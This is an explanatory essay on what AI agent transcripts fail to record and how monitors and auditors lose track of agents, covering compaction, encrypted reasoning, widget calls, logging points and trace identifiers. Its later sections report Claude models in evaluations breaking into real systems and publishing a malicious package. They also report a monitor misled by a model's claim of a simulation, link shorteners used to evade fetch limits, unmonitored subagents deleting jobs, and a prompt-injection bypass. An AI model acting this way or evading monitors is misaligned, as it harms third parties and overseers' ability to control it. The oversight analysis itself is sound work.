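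The easiest improvement is to have the program report what it did as well as what it found. OpenAI recommends that developers specify the exact form of the program's output, including the evidence the answer needs, and ask for an explicit failure when a required result is missing. For the receipts, the program could print that it requested 240, loaded 237, skipped three (with their claim numbers) and found 12 mismatches. This takes perhaps fifty extra tokens and reveals the three failures, but not the problem with the euro receipts, which the program counted as matches.

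Someone has to check the code against the receipts to find the euro error. The code is in the transcript in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions, which is an advantage over most off-transcript paths. If the developer also saved the receipts, an auditor can run a corrected comparison on the same data without a model. Otherwise the auditor has to fetch the receipts again, and someone may have changed them. Even the saved version may differ from the original, because Anthropic accepts only text in results that go to a program. The receipt tool must therefore convert each photographed receipt to text first, and if it misreads a digit, the log will contain the wrong amount.

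Programs also change what a user's approval covers. OpenAI recommends direct calls for anything that writes data or needs approval, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary", although a program that calls an MCP tool can pause and wait for approval. Code Mode can also pause at a single call, and the application can show the user the method and its arguments. In some Hermes sessions, the user approves a whole script before it runs, when the arguments of its later calls may not exist yet. Nous Research explains that in a local session where the user typed the request, the script's file operations run without a prompt and only its terminal commands require permission. A log entry that reads "approved" could therefore refer to a single call, a whole script, or only a script's terminal commands.

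### Data that goes to tools but not to the model

Tools also need some information that the model doesn't, such as a database connection or the logged-in user's identity. Agent frameworks provide a local context object for this, which is ordinary program data that the harness passes to tools during a run. OpenAI lists local context, along with the instructions, model and tools, as part of an agent's definition in its Agents SDK.

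The expense assistant might keep the staff member's employee number and an approval limit of $500 in such an object. When the model calls the approval tool for a $620 claim, the tool reads the limit and rejects the claim. The transcript shows the call and the rejection, but it includes the $500 limit only if the developer put it in the error message. If an administrator raises the limit to $1,000 the following week, the same call will succeed, and the two transcripts won't show why.

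The objects that the harness keeps from the model are easy to find in the source code but nearly impossible to find in the logs. An auditor can compare the inputs the model can fill in with the parameters of the function that runs. The harness supplies any extra parameters, along with anything the function reads from shared settings.

Harnesses may also store a tool's full result as an artifact and give the model a shorter version. When a program's printed output exceeds 50 KB, Hermes shows the model the beginning and the end, saves the full text on disk and gives the model the file's location. The model can open the file with another tool call, so the transcript shows whether it tried. However, the file is in a cache folder, which is a poor place to keep evidence.

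Code Mode gives the developer more control over what the model receives through `transformResult`, a function that can reshape a finished result before it reaches the model. Cloudflare records the original result first, so the audit record might contain 240 complete rows when the model received only a count. An investigator therefore also needs the transformed result, or the version of the transforming code that ran that day. The opposite mismatch can occur when a result is too large for the audit record. The runtime then stores a note that it left the result out, but the model can still receive all of it.

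Different parts of a Claude Code hook script's output go to different places. In an example from Anthropic, a hook runs a code formatter after every file edit. If the hook returns text in the `additionalContext` field, that text enters Claude's context. Ordinary printed output from a hook that succeeds goes only to the debug log. The example shows the edit in the user's terminal but marks the formatter's message as hidden.

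Either choice can mislead someone. With the formatter, the model may be notified that the file has changed since its edit, while the user sees only the original edit. If a developer's hook scans edited files and prints "this file contains a password" but then exits normally, the warning reaches neither Claude nor the user. Anyone who relies on a hook as a safety check should trigger it on purpose and see where the message appears.

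Anthropic's documentation is also inconsistent about long hook output. The formatter example warns that text in `additionalContext` enters the context "without truncation", but the release notes describe a saved file and a preview. The two may describe different versions or different kinds of output. A test with a long message would show what a particular installation does.

### Results that disappear during a run

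Even if the model read every receipt itself, it might not still have them all when it wrote its answer. The 120,000 tokens would exceed context editing's default threshold of 100,000. If the developer had turned that feature on, Claude would lose the earliest receipts before it finished, and its list of mismatches would depend on what it had noted while reading.

The developer's history keeps the original results, as the policy document example showed, but it is hard to establish which of them the model still had at a given step. The API reports only totals, such as eight tool uses and 50,000 tokens cleared. Because the server clears the oldest results first, an investigator can usually work out which eight those were, but only with the settings from that run. Anthropic lets developers exempt particular tools from clearing. The server can also clear the inputs of old calls, so that the model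 no longer has the details of what it asked for. When the API streams a response, the totals arrive in the last update, so a logger that stops when the text stops will miss them.

Context editing can also remove old reasoning. If a developer turns this on without setting how many turns of reasoning to keep, it keeps reasoning from only the most recent turn, even on models that would otherwise keep all of it.

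Some companies also route model requests through a gateway, a server that lets one application use several providers, and the gateway can edit the context. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* describes a gateway that passes on Claude Code's clearing instructions unchanged when the request goes to Anthropic. For many other providers, the gateway applies the edits itself. To compact a conversation, it calls a separate model to write a summary and inserts that summary into the prompt. An auditor who has the harness's log and knows the provider's rules could still reconstruct the context incorrectly if they didn't know about the gateway.

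### Histories replaced by summaries

With compaction, whether the original history survives depends on which kind the developer uses. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* compares two that run on its servers.

With threshold compaction, the API writes a summary when the conversation reaches a set size (150,000 tokens by default) and returns it in a compaction block. The developer adds the block to the history as usual, and from then on the API ignores everything before it. The older messages stay in the developer's copy unless someone trims them. With on-demand compaction, the developer's code requests a summary and replaces the messages it covers with that summary. The original messages survive only if the code saved them first.

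Anthropic's software development kits also offer compaction, and this version replaces the entire message history with a summary. If a tool call has no result yet, the kit deletes it before writing the summary, and Claude issues the call again later if it still needs to. A log made from the final history won't contain the deleted call.

| Change to the context | Does the developer's history keep the original? | Can the developer read what replaced it? |
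|---|---|---|
| Clearing old tool results on Anthropic's servers | Yes | Yes, a placeholder |
| Anthropic's threshold compaction | Yes, unless someone trims it | Yes |
| Anthropic's on-demand compaction | Only if the code saves it before the swap | Yes |
| Compaction in Anthropic's developer kits | No, unless a separate log has it | Yes |
| OpenAI's compaction | Yes, unless someone drops the older items | No |

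The difference in the last column matters in an investigation. Suppose the expense assistant opens the travel policy early in a long session, and the policy requires a director's signature on claims from the Lisbon office. After compaction, the assistant approves a Lisbon claim without one. If the investigator can read the summary and it omits the rule, the omission probably explains the approval. If the summary includes the rule, the model had the rule and approved the claim anyway. If the summary is encrypted, the investigator can't tell which of these happened.

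The summary's contents also depend on the prompt used to write it, and developers can replace the default one. *Compaction*, AWS's guide to using the feature with Claude, gives a sample replacement that focuses on code snippets, variable names and technical decisions. That focus suits a programming task, but the resulting summary could easily leave out a signature rule. The prompt belongs in the record with the summary.

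The newer, on-demand version signs each summary, and the API rejects it if someone has altered the text, so a summary that the API later accepted is the one the server wrote. Anthropic lets a developer request the summary in the background while the agent keeps working, then swap it in when it arrives. The log needs to record when the swap happened, because the model used the full history until then.

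A team's usage data may show that compaction took place even if the team saved no summary. AWS warns that the headline token counts leave out the tokens used for compaction, which appear in a separate list called `usage.iterations`. A team that saved only the headline counts would not have this evidence. In one AWS example, the list shows a compaction step that summarized 180,000 input tokens, followed by an ordinary step with 23,000.

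Compaction also affects researchers who test agents. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has an automatic setting that by default compacts the context when it is 90% full. Two runs of the same test can therefore leave different information in the model's context if one produces longer tool results.

### Records the developer stores but cannot read

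OpenAI describes the encrypted item in its compacted history as opaque, meaning only its own service can use the contents. In OpenAI's sample response, the user's original request stays readable and the encrypted item follows it. A developer reading such a record could tell what the user asked for, but not what the agent had learned by that point.

OpenAI suggests that developers drop items from before the latest compaction to keep requests small. This doesn't harm the conversation, because the encrypted item carries the state forward. But many simple agents use the same list as both their next input and their only log. Dropping items from that list replaces a readable record with one that nobody at the company running the agent can read. Developers should write each item to a separate log before dropping it.

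*Session compaction*, a proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, would make compaction more visible to users. The protocol is a standard that connects agents to the applications people use them in. The proposal would add an update showing when compaction starts and whether it succeeds, and the update could include an unencrypted summary for display. This text should represent the retained summary faithfully but leave out internal instructions, so an auditor would get something close to what the model received, though perhaps not the exact text.

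The model's reasoning often comes back encrypted as well. When Claude reasons before answering, the response contains a thinking block. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the block's `signature` field holds the full reasoning in encrypted form, and its readable field holds either a summary or nothing. On the newer models, the readable field is empty unless the developer asks for the summary. Some responses also contain redacted blocks, which have no readable text under any setting.

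AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and that the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Users can easily miss such a change because the logs keep the same general shape. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening Claude Code's saved sessions to read the reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text.

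Even when a summary is present, it is weaker evidence than it looks. A separate model writes it, and the reasoning model never receives it. On the next request, Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and gives the model its original reasoning instead. The summary may still be a good guide to what the model thought and what it later worked from, but the developer can't check.

OpenAI doesn't return the raw reasoning either, but its usage data includes the number of reasoning tokens, so an auditor can see that the model reasoned at length before an odd decision without learning what it considered.

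An encrypted block in the log doesn't prove that the model received it later. Switching models partway through a conversation can drop earlier reasoning without an error. For example, switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 drops it, while the reverse switch keeps it on Anthropic's own API. OpenAI reuses reasoning only within a model family, and leaves out incompatible reasoning even when the developer has set the API to include reasoning from all turns. An auditor should therefore record which model produced each step before assuming that the agent still had its reasoning for an earlier choice.

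On its newest models, Anthropic checks whether the messages before a thinking block have changed, and it can reject the request if they have. Removing an employee's name from an early message in a stored conversation might therefore stop an investigator from resuming it. A team that needs to redact its logs should redact a copy and keep the original under restricted access. Thinking blocks from some of these models also work only in the account that produced them, or in one linked to it.

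Developers who want readable summaries have to request them before the run. Anthropic bills for the full reasoning either way, but the answer starts appearing sooner without the summaries. Developers can't rely on asking Claude to write out its reasoning afterwards, because several of the newer models may refuse.

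## Working out what the model, monitors and auditors cannot check

Anyone who supervises an agent by reading its transcript assumes that the record is complete, that it is accurate, that it shows when and in what order things happened, and that the reader can understand it. Most off-transcript paths break only one or two of these four assumptions, and the remedy depends on which ones. Saving more data will fill a gap in the record, but it won't help with an entry that is wrong or that nobody can understand.

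The assumption that fails most often is that the transcript is complete. A click on the expense widget's Approve button changes 240 claims in the database and may add nothing to the transcript. App-only tools, a widget's direct fetches, the data a harness passes to a tool and the sites a helper script contacts all leave the same kind of unmarked gap. As a result, a session in which the user edited three claims can produce the same transcript as one in which the user edited none.

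Inaccurate entries are probably rarer but do more harm, because a reader who finds an answer stops looking. Examples include a widget's message recorded under the user's name, a success code for a context update that the host never passed on, and a history missing its `caller` fields, which makes it look as if the model read all 240 receipts.

Timing problems are harder to notice because a transcript looks like a sequence of events. Suppose the expense server logs an edit to claim 31 at 10:02, and at 10:03 the assistant sends the manager a note with the old amount. Whether the assistant was careless depends on when the host delivered the widget's update. The host may have held the update until the user's next message or overwritten it with a later one. Background compaction raises the same problem.

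The fourth assumption fails when the data is in the log but the person or program reading it can't interpret it. Encrypted reasoning and encrypted summaries are the clearest cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes another, in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its fetch tool. A log could record such a request correctly and in the right place, but a reader still couldn't tell from the short address where it led.

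### Who sees what in the expense example

How much each reader loses depends on the setup. The table below assumes one that gives readers fairly generous access. The company runs its own chat client on Claude and saves every message to and from Claude's API, including readable summaries of the reasoning, which the client also shows to the user. The client follows the MCP Apps specification, and the widget reports only the latest edit to the model. The monitor reads the saved messages as they arrive. The auditor works a month later with the same messages and access to the company's database and current settings, but has no logs from the expense server or the network.

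| Path | Model | User | Monitor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 240 rows sent to the widget | Does not see | Sees | Does not see | Sees in part |
| The user's three edits | Sees in part | Sees | Sees in part | Sees in part |
| The call behind the Approve button | Does not see | Sees in part | Does not see | Sees in part |
| The receipts passed to the checking program | Sees in part | Sees in part | Sees | Sees |
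| The $500 limit that the harness gives the approval tool | Does not see | Does not see | Does not see | Sees in part |
| The helper script's request to the exchange-rate site | Does not see | Does not see | Does not see | Does not see |
| The model's full reasoning | Sees | Sees in part | Sees in part | Sees in part |

The receipts row is the exception because the monitor can read more than the model does. The model receives 12 lines, while the monitor can read all 240 receipts in the message history, which could help it catch the euro receipts that the program missed. But if one receipt contains a planted instruction to approve everything, the monitor may raise an alarm about text that never reached the model. The monitor is also a language model, so it may instead follow the instruction. Anthropic's engineers kept tool results away from the Claude Code classifier because of this second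 risk.

The user sees the Approve button's call only in part, because the label is on the screen and the call is not.

Most of the auditor's partial views come from the database, which shows the current state. It has the $48 for claim 31, but not the $84 that the user replaced, unless the company keeps old versions. It shows that the claims are approved, but not what was on the screen at the time. The settings also show the current approval limit, which may differ from the limit during the run.

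An auditor from outside the company usually has much less access than this. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future. But reviewers in that position are checking a company's account of its records, so most entries in their column of a table like this one would be "does not see".

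### The questions that go unanswered

The model can't determine from its context whether the claims have gone through, whether the total it quoted ten minutes ago is still correct, or whether its list of mismatched receipts is complete. It could check the first two with a tool, but only if a developer had supplied one and something in the context prompted the model to call it.

Users can see the widget clearly but little else. The finance user can't check whether "12 receipts do not match" agrees with the receipts, or find out which outside site received details of the foreign-currency claims. If the assistant approves a claim by itself later in the session, the widget may still show the old status.

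A monitor has to judge during the run whether the user authorised an action, but it can't do this reliably when a widget's messages appear unmarked under the user's name. Without access to the limit, it also can't judge whether approving a $620 claim was a breach.

Auditors mostly ask what caused an outcome. Suppose the company pays claim 112 at $190, although the user remembers cutting it to $19. Perhaps the server never saved the edit, a colleague changed the amount back, or the model called a tool with a figure it had read earlier. Requests from a button and from the model look the same to the server. The auditor can search the transcript for a call by the model, but finding none rules out the model only if the transcript includes every call that the model and its programs made.

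The auditor will find it even harder to establish whether the edit was in the model's context when it replied. The server stores the edit and the transcript records the reply, but connecting them requires the context from that step, which the widget may have since overwritten. The auditor also cannot easily check whether the opening summary matched its data. The server wrote "240 claims ready for review" from rows that it sent only to the widget, and some of those rows have changed by the time the auditor looks.

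A model's answers to researchers' questions provide some evidence, but they can't replace a record of what the model received. Researchers can reload a transcript up to some point and insert a question, as Anthropic did when it investigated the four break-ins described below. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the answers depended on how the researchers asked. One model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its ordinary answers and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note.

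### When the evidence was in the transcripts all along

Several of these questions can be answered only by recording more. Fuller records do not necessarily mean better oversight, however, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a good test of whether they do, because the transcripts existed and contained the evidence.

The incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner gave it access. In four incidents, Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and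 the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The transcript of that run covers 1,881 actions.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day, staff had identified three incidents involving six runs. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the logs for about three months before anyone at Anthropic noticed it.

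The review still missed a fourth incident, from January. To work quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts, and found the incident, in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from its red team, non-cybersecurity evaluations, training environments, subagents and other sources. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer look. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe, which gave some assurance that there weren't more. Anthropic had found all four before the larger scan, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that finding them required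 it.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the delay occurred mainly because the company generally ran automated reviews on a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. It monitored only some high-risk evaluations in real time. Its monitoring work had focused on employees' use of agents and neglected evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the open connection, so they also had no particular reason to suspect these runs.

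*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the August Risk Report, says that one monitor read a quarter of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. According to the blog, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all fell in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic argues that its monitoring would reveal badly misbehaving models. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't revealed these cases, and that the company went looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

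Network logs might have exposed the problem sooner than transcripts. Anthropic concedes that it and its partner could have reviewed both more thoroughly. Recognising a problem in a transcript takes judgement, because the exercise was to attack things. A network log from a machine that is supposed to have no internet connection is much easier to check, because any successful connection to an outside address shows that something is wrong. US congressman Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected such logs and who was responsible for reviewing them, and complained in September that the company hadn't answered.

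### A monitor that believed the model

Reading every transcript would not have been enough either. After the incidents, Anthropic ran three of the transcripts through part of its offline monitoring system, which checks records after a run. The monitor is a language model instructed to look for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour, followed by a filter for false alarms. It flagged around 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

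Another of the incidents suggests that monitors should sometimes read reasoning. An internal research model broke into a stranger's system, eventually recognised that it belonged to a real company, and wrote as much. The monitor flagged that run, but probably wouldn't have without the model's remarks. It flagged nothing in the messages, calls and results, perhaps because they don't clearly show that anyone was harmed.

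The Claude Code classifier, which never receives the agent's prose, shows a similar split: it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because it is instructed to allow capture-the-flag work. A team with the budget could run a monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. That would have worked on these two transcripts, but two is a very small sample, and the second run would add false alarms.

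Sampling makes a weak monitor much less likely to catch a long attack. If the monitor had drawn single actions at random from the Mythos 5 run at the 0.2% rate, it would have read about four of the 1,881. If it flagged 1% of what it read, the chance of at least one flag would be about 4%; if it flagged 50%, the chance would be about 85%. These estimates are rough because suspicious actions come in clusters, but they suggest that a low sampling rate is tolerable for a long attack only when the monitor is good at recognising one.

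Anthropic's own staff made much the same mistake as the monitor. In July the company wrote that Claude believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. In September it withdrew that reading, saying it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the results indicated a real system. In the run itself, about 1% of the model's actions came with reasoning that clearly identified the system as real.

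So the transcript was complete in the ordinary sense but still misleading about what investigators most wanted to know. Compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, made it even harder to interpret. The researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this peaked at about 88% shortly after the model decided to publish the package. The share had already dropped a long way by the first compaction, around action 870, and then it fell to nearly zero. After a second compaction, around action 1,690, it jumped to about 40%. The rates alone don't show what caused these changes, but an investigator who ignored the compactions could easily attribute them to something the model had just seen.

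The full transcripts are still useful. Anthropic could spend weeks testing competing explanations in the Mythos 5 case only because the researchers had transcripts to replay and edit. In another case, from the Risk Report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, which ran without permission checks or monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to the blog's account, Anthropic believes that this agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm it, because there is no monitoring record.

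### The case for leaving things out

Keeping data away from a model is often the right choice. Programs that filter data before the model reads it save tokens, sometimes improve the results, and reduce the model's exposure to hostile text. Willison (2026) describes the danger of such text in Claude's chat product, where the model can read private memories and use a tool to fetch web pages. A page can contain instructions to leak those memories through the addresses the tool visits. Anthropic restricted which addresses the tool could open, but a researcher, Ayush Paul, found a way around the restriction. If receipts go only to a program, hostile text in them doesn't reach the model unless the program prints it.

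More data can also overwhelm the people and programs that review it. Anthropic's monitoring pipeline passes about 50 agent runs a week to human researchers. At that pace, they would need about 3,500 years to read the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's large scan flagged. In spring 2026, automated checks on its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, were flagging problems faster than staff could deal with them. Anthropic later found that reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct warnings as false positives. Its cybersecurity classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three incident transcripts it tested, so they would have blocked all three incidents. But Anthropic doesn't use them in these evaluations because they flag too much legitimate cybersecurity work.

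These are good arguments for giving the model and the monitor less to read, but much weaker ones for keeping no record. The expense server can log all three edits without sending them to the model, and an auditor can retrieve them later even if no monitor has read them. Storage costs money, but far less than having a model read the same data at every step. Privacy is the exception, because somebody could steal or misuse the extra copy of 240 employees' expenses.

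## Choosing where to record and how to join the records

When the finance user clicks Approve, the request goes from the host to the expense server and then to the company's database. All three could log it, but each would record something different. The harness would record nothing, because the click doesn't involve the model. A company that wants to know who changed claim 112 therefore needs more than one log and a way to match their entries.

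### Five places to keep a log

| Logging point | What it can record | What it usually misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Messages sent to the model, the model's tool calls and the results | Clicks in a widget, and the tool server's work behind each result | Whoever runs the agent |
| Host | The widget's messages, the approval dialogs and the user's answers | The content of a widget's direct fetches, and the server's work | The maker of the chat client |
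| Gateway between host and tool servers | Every request that passes through it, from the model or a widget | Traffic that takes another route, and what the user saw | Usually the company's IT staff |
| Tool server | Requests, its own work, and data it sent only to the widget | Whether a button or the model made the request, and what the model received | The server's developer, often another company |
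| System that holds the data | Every change, and reads if the owner turns read logging on | The reason for a change, and often the person behind it | The data's owner |

The harness and the host are often parts of one program, but a developer may log only one of them. The harness has the best record of what the company sent to the model.

The host handles some events that no other component does. Under the specification by Salomon and colleagues, a widget can ask the host to open a web address or save a file. The expense widget already holds all 240 rows, so it could turn them into a spreadsheet and pass it to the host for download without contacting the expense server again. The host should ask the user to confirm the download. The host's log is probably the only one that would show the export.

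A gateway can log tool calls without reading anything private. The July 2026 revision of MCP requires every request over HTTP to carry the type of operation and the tool's name in its headers, and servers reject a request whose headers and body disagree (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can therefore record that someone called the approval tool at 10:04 without opening the body, which contains employees' expenses. It can't record which batch they approved unless it reads the body. It also misses tool servers that run on the user's own machine, because their messages never cross the network.

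The same revision made a tool server's log harder to interpret without other records. Under the previous version, a server could give each client a session identifier, which the client had to include in every later request, so an auditor could group a session's calls. The revision removed that identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that clients may mix unrelated requests on one connection, so an auditor can't assume that neighbouring entries belong to the same conversation. An auditor can't rely on the client's name either, because each client reports its own name and the protocol doesn't verify it.

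The database is the only one of the five that every change to a claim must reach. If a colleague changed claim 112 back to $190 in the ordinary accounting software, no agent log would show it, but the database's change history would. That history may not show who asked for a change, though, because tool servers often connect to a database through a single shared account. Every change made through the expense server would then appear under the server's name. A company that can add only one log should probably add a change history to the database, and then a log at the host if it can add a second.

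A log's usefulness also depends on who controls it, because the owner decides what to keep and who may read it. In early 2026, Dey and Viradecha tested the programming interface of Agentverse, a platform that hosts other people's agents (*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, 2026). Developers could fetch only recent log entries, had to keep requesting new ones, and couldn't search them. Anyone who needed older entries had to copy them before they became unavailable.

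### A log that depended on the answer

A 2025 fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can find and summarise a company's documents, shows why the exact point of logging matters. When Copilot reads a file for a user, it normally adds an entry to an audit log that the company's administrators can search. Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security firm Pistachio, noticed on 4 July that this sometimes didn't happen. Korman writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that the record of a file could go missing when Copilot's answer didn't link to it. heise online's *AI assistant* describes what remained as an empty log entry, so an administrator might have known that someone had used Copilot but not what it had read.

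A user could cause this deliberately, for any file. An employee about to join a competitor could have used Copilot to go through confidential documents without leaving a record of which ones. It also happened by accident, as it did to Korman when he was trying to generate log entries to test a product. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same fault a year earlier.

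Korman's post doesn't identify the cause. The pattern suggests that Copilot took the file names for the log from the references in its answer, not from the step that opened the files. That would work in most tests, because most answers include references.

The problem with this design is that Copilot can read a file without displaying a link to it. Copilot has read the file once its text leaves storage. The link appears later, and a user's request, a formatting choice or a product redesign could remove it. The code that fetches the file should therefore write the log entry. In the strictest version, it writes the entry first and withholds the file if that fails. A logging outage would then stop people's work, so a company may want this version only for its most sensitive files.

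For the expense widget, the server should log that it sent 240 rows even if the user scrolled through only the first 30. A record of the 30 would also be useful, for instance in a dispute about what the user knew when approving the batch, but it can't replace the access record.

Caching makes it harder to record every read at the server. Since July 2026, an MCP server can specify how long a host may cache a document and whether several users may share the cached copy. If ten people's assistants use that copy, the server may log only one read, and only the host or harness can log the other nine.

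A second log could have exposed the fault in Copilot. Microsoft 365 deliberately doesn't record Copilot's reads as ordinary file accesses by the user, and Korman agrees with that choice because the user never opened the file directly. But that choice apparently made the Copilot entry the only record of each read, so an administrator had nothing to compare it with.

### The dispute over telling customers

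On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would be out on 17 August and that Pistachio could publish the day after that. It would not issue a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Korman quotes Microsoft as first saying that it issues these numbers when customers must act to protect themselves, and that this fix would reach them automatically. When Korman objected that Microsoft's published policy was different, its security team explained that it had rated the fault "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that this second reason fits the policy but thinks the policy is wrong. In a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers.

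Microsoft's side is public mainly through Korman's account, and the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* also rests on that one post. Even so, Korman has the better argument. The automatic fix could make the log reliable from August onwards, but it couldn't restore the missing entries, so it didn't remove the whole problem and wasn't a good reason for silence. A hospital that searches its log for everyone who opened a patient's file in June 2025 may still get a wrong answer, and without a notice from Microsoft it has no reason to doubt the result. Customers did need to do something, which was to stop treating the absence of a Copilot entry before 18 August as proof that Copilot hadn't read a file.

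Another gap opened within weeks in a related product, Copilot Studio, which is Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs found that it failed to log certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, including changes to an agent's sharing, authentication and logging settings. Microsoft corrected this by 5 October, but logging later became unreliable again for two of the four kinds of event that Datadog had reported. Losing the record of a change to logging settings is particularly bad, because that change may explain other gaps.

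### What "auditable communication" requires

Under the heading of "auditable communication" between a widget and its host, the MCP Apps specification by Salomon and colleagues lists three tasks for the host: validate every message from the widget, reject malformed ones, and log the widget's calls. None of the three carries the MUST or SHOULD that the specification uses for requirements and recommendations. The only logging task with a SHOULD is recording the security settings that determine which outside domains a widget may contact.

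"Auditable" therefore means that the messages have a standard structure and pass through a host that can log them. The short version of the Model Context Protocol proposal uses a more accurate word, "loggable". The July 2026 announcement makes the stronger promise that every action from a widget "goes through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call". The specification makes that possible, but a host can comply without logging widget calls or asking for consent.

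The developer also decides whether to log results as well as calls, how long to keep entries, and whether to let customers have a copy. For the expense assistant, the host's most useful addition would be the origin of each call, which isn't available to the server. The next most useful would be a record of what happened to each context update, including whether the host ever attached it to a request to the model.

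A widget can also send its own log messages to the host. These can help diagnose a fault, but the host should label them as self-reported by the widget.

A company that builds its own chat client can log all of this, but a company whose staff use ChatGPT or Claude depends on what the vendor records and releases, and may have to rely on its own server and database logs.

### A shared identifier

Matching entries from different logs by time alone is unreliable, because two people may click Approve in the same second and the clocks on different machines differ. Developers usually solve this with a trace identifier, a long random value that the first component to handle an event generates, logs and passes on with the request. Each later component logs the same value.

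The July 2026 revision of MCP fixed the name and place of this value. It goes in the request's `_meta` field under the key `traceparent`. The specification gives this example:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The format comes from the W3C, the web's main standards body. The first two characters give the format's version. The next 32 are the trace identifier, which stays the same throughout the trace. The following 16 identify the step that sent the request, so the receiver can record it as the parent of its own step. The last two hold settings, including whether the sender may have recorded the trace.

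Several MCP libraries did this before the standard covered it. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal that settled the names, if they were left undocumented, one developer might add a prefix to the key and another might not, and their logs would no longer match.

Tracing remains optional, however, and a library that supports it may record nothing. *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) added it to MCP's Python library, where it stays inactive until the developer connects a tracing system. According to *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*, the Ruby library guarantees only that the trace context keys pass through unchanged. The MCP Apps specification has no rule about trace identifiers, so the host's developer has to decide whether to start a trace when the user clicks in a widget. The host can also record which tool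 call opened the widget, since the specification lets it pass that call's identifier to the widget.

MCP requests have their own `id`, but it is a poor substitute for a trace identifier. It must be unique only among the sender's unanswered requests, so a client may reuse it later. If a connection breaks and the client loses a response, the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) requires the client to resend the request under a new `id`. One click could then produce two requests that look unrelated, unless the host gives both the same trace identifier.

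### What OpenTelemetry records by default

The `traceparent` key is meant for OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic record is a span, which covers one operation from start to finish. Spans that share a trace identifier make up a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives standard names to the details of a model call and ranks those details by how strongly it recommends that a library include them.

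The type of operation and the provider are required, as is a conversation identifier when the library has one. The model that answered, the number of tokens in and out, and the reason the model stopped are recommended. The messages sent to the model, its replies, the system instructions and the list of tools are opt-in, so a library leaves them out unless the developer asks for them.

A default trace of the expense assistant would therefore show the model call, which model answered, and perhaps that it used 3,100 input tokens. It wouldn't contain the travel policy, the summary line or the user's request, so a team that assumes tracing gives it a transcript will find this text missing when it first needs it.

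This default makes sense because messages are likely to contain personal data, and traces are typically open to many engineers and sometimes stored on another company's servers. If a developer turns on message recording, the messages must appear in the order the software sent them to the model. The result is close to the step-by-step record of context that an auditor would want, although libraries may shorten the messages and the provider may edit the context after receiving it.

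The conventions are still in development, and OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, so a team should check which version its library follows. Older libraries keep their old field names unless a developer switches them, so two parts of one system may use different names for the same thing. MCP is retiring its logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry instead, or plain error output for servers on the user's machine. The old feature will keep working for at least a year.

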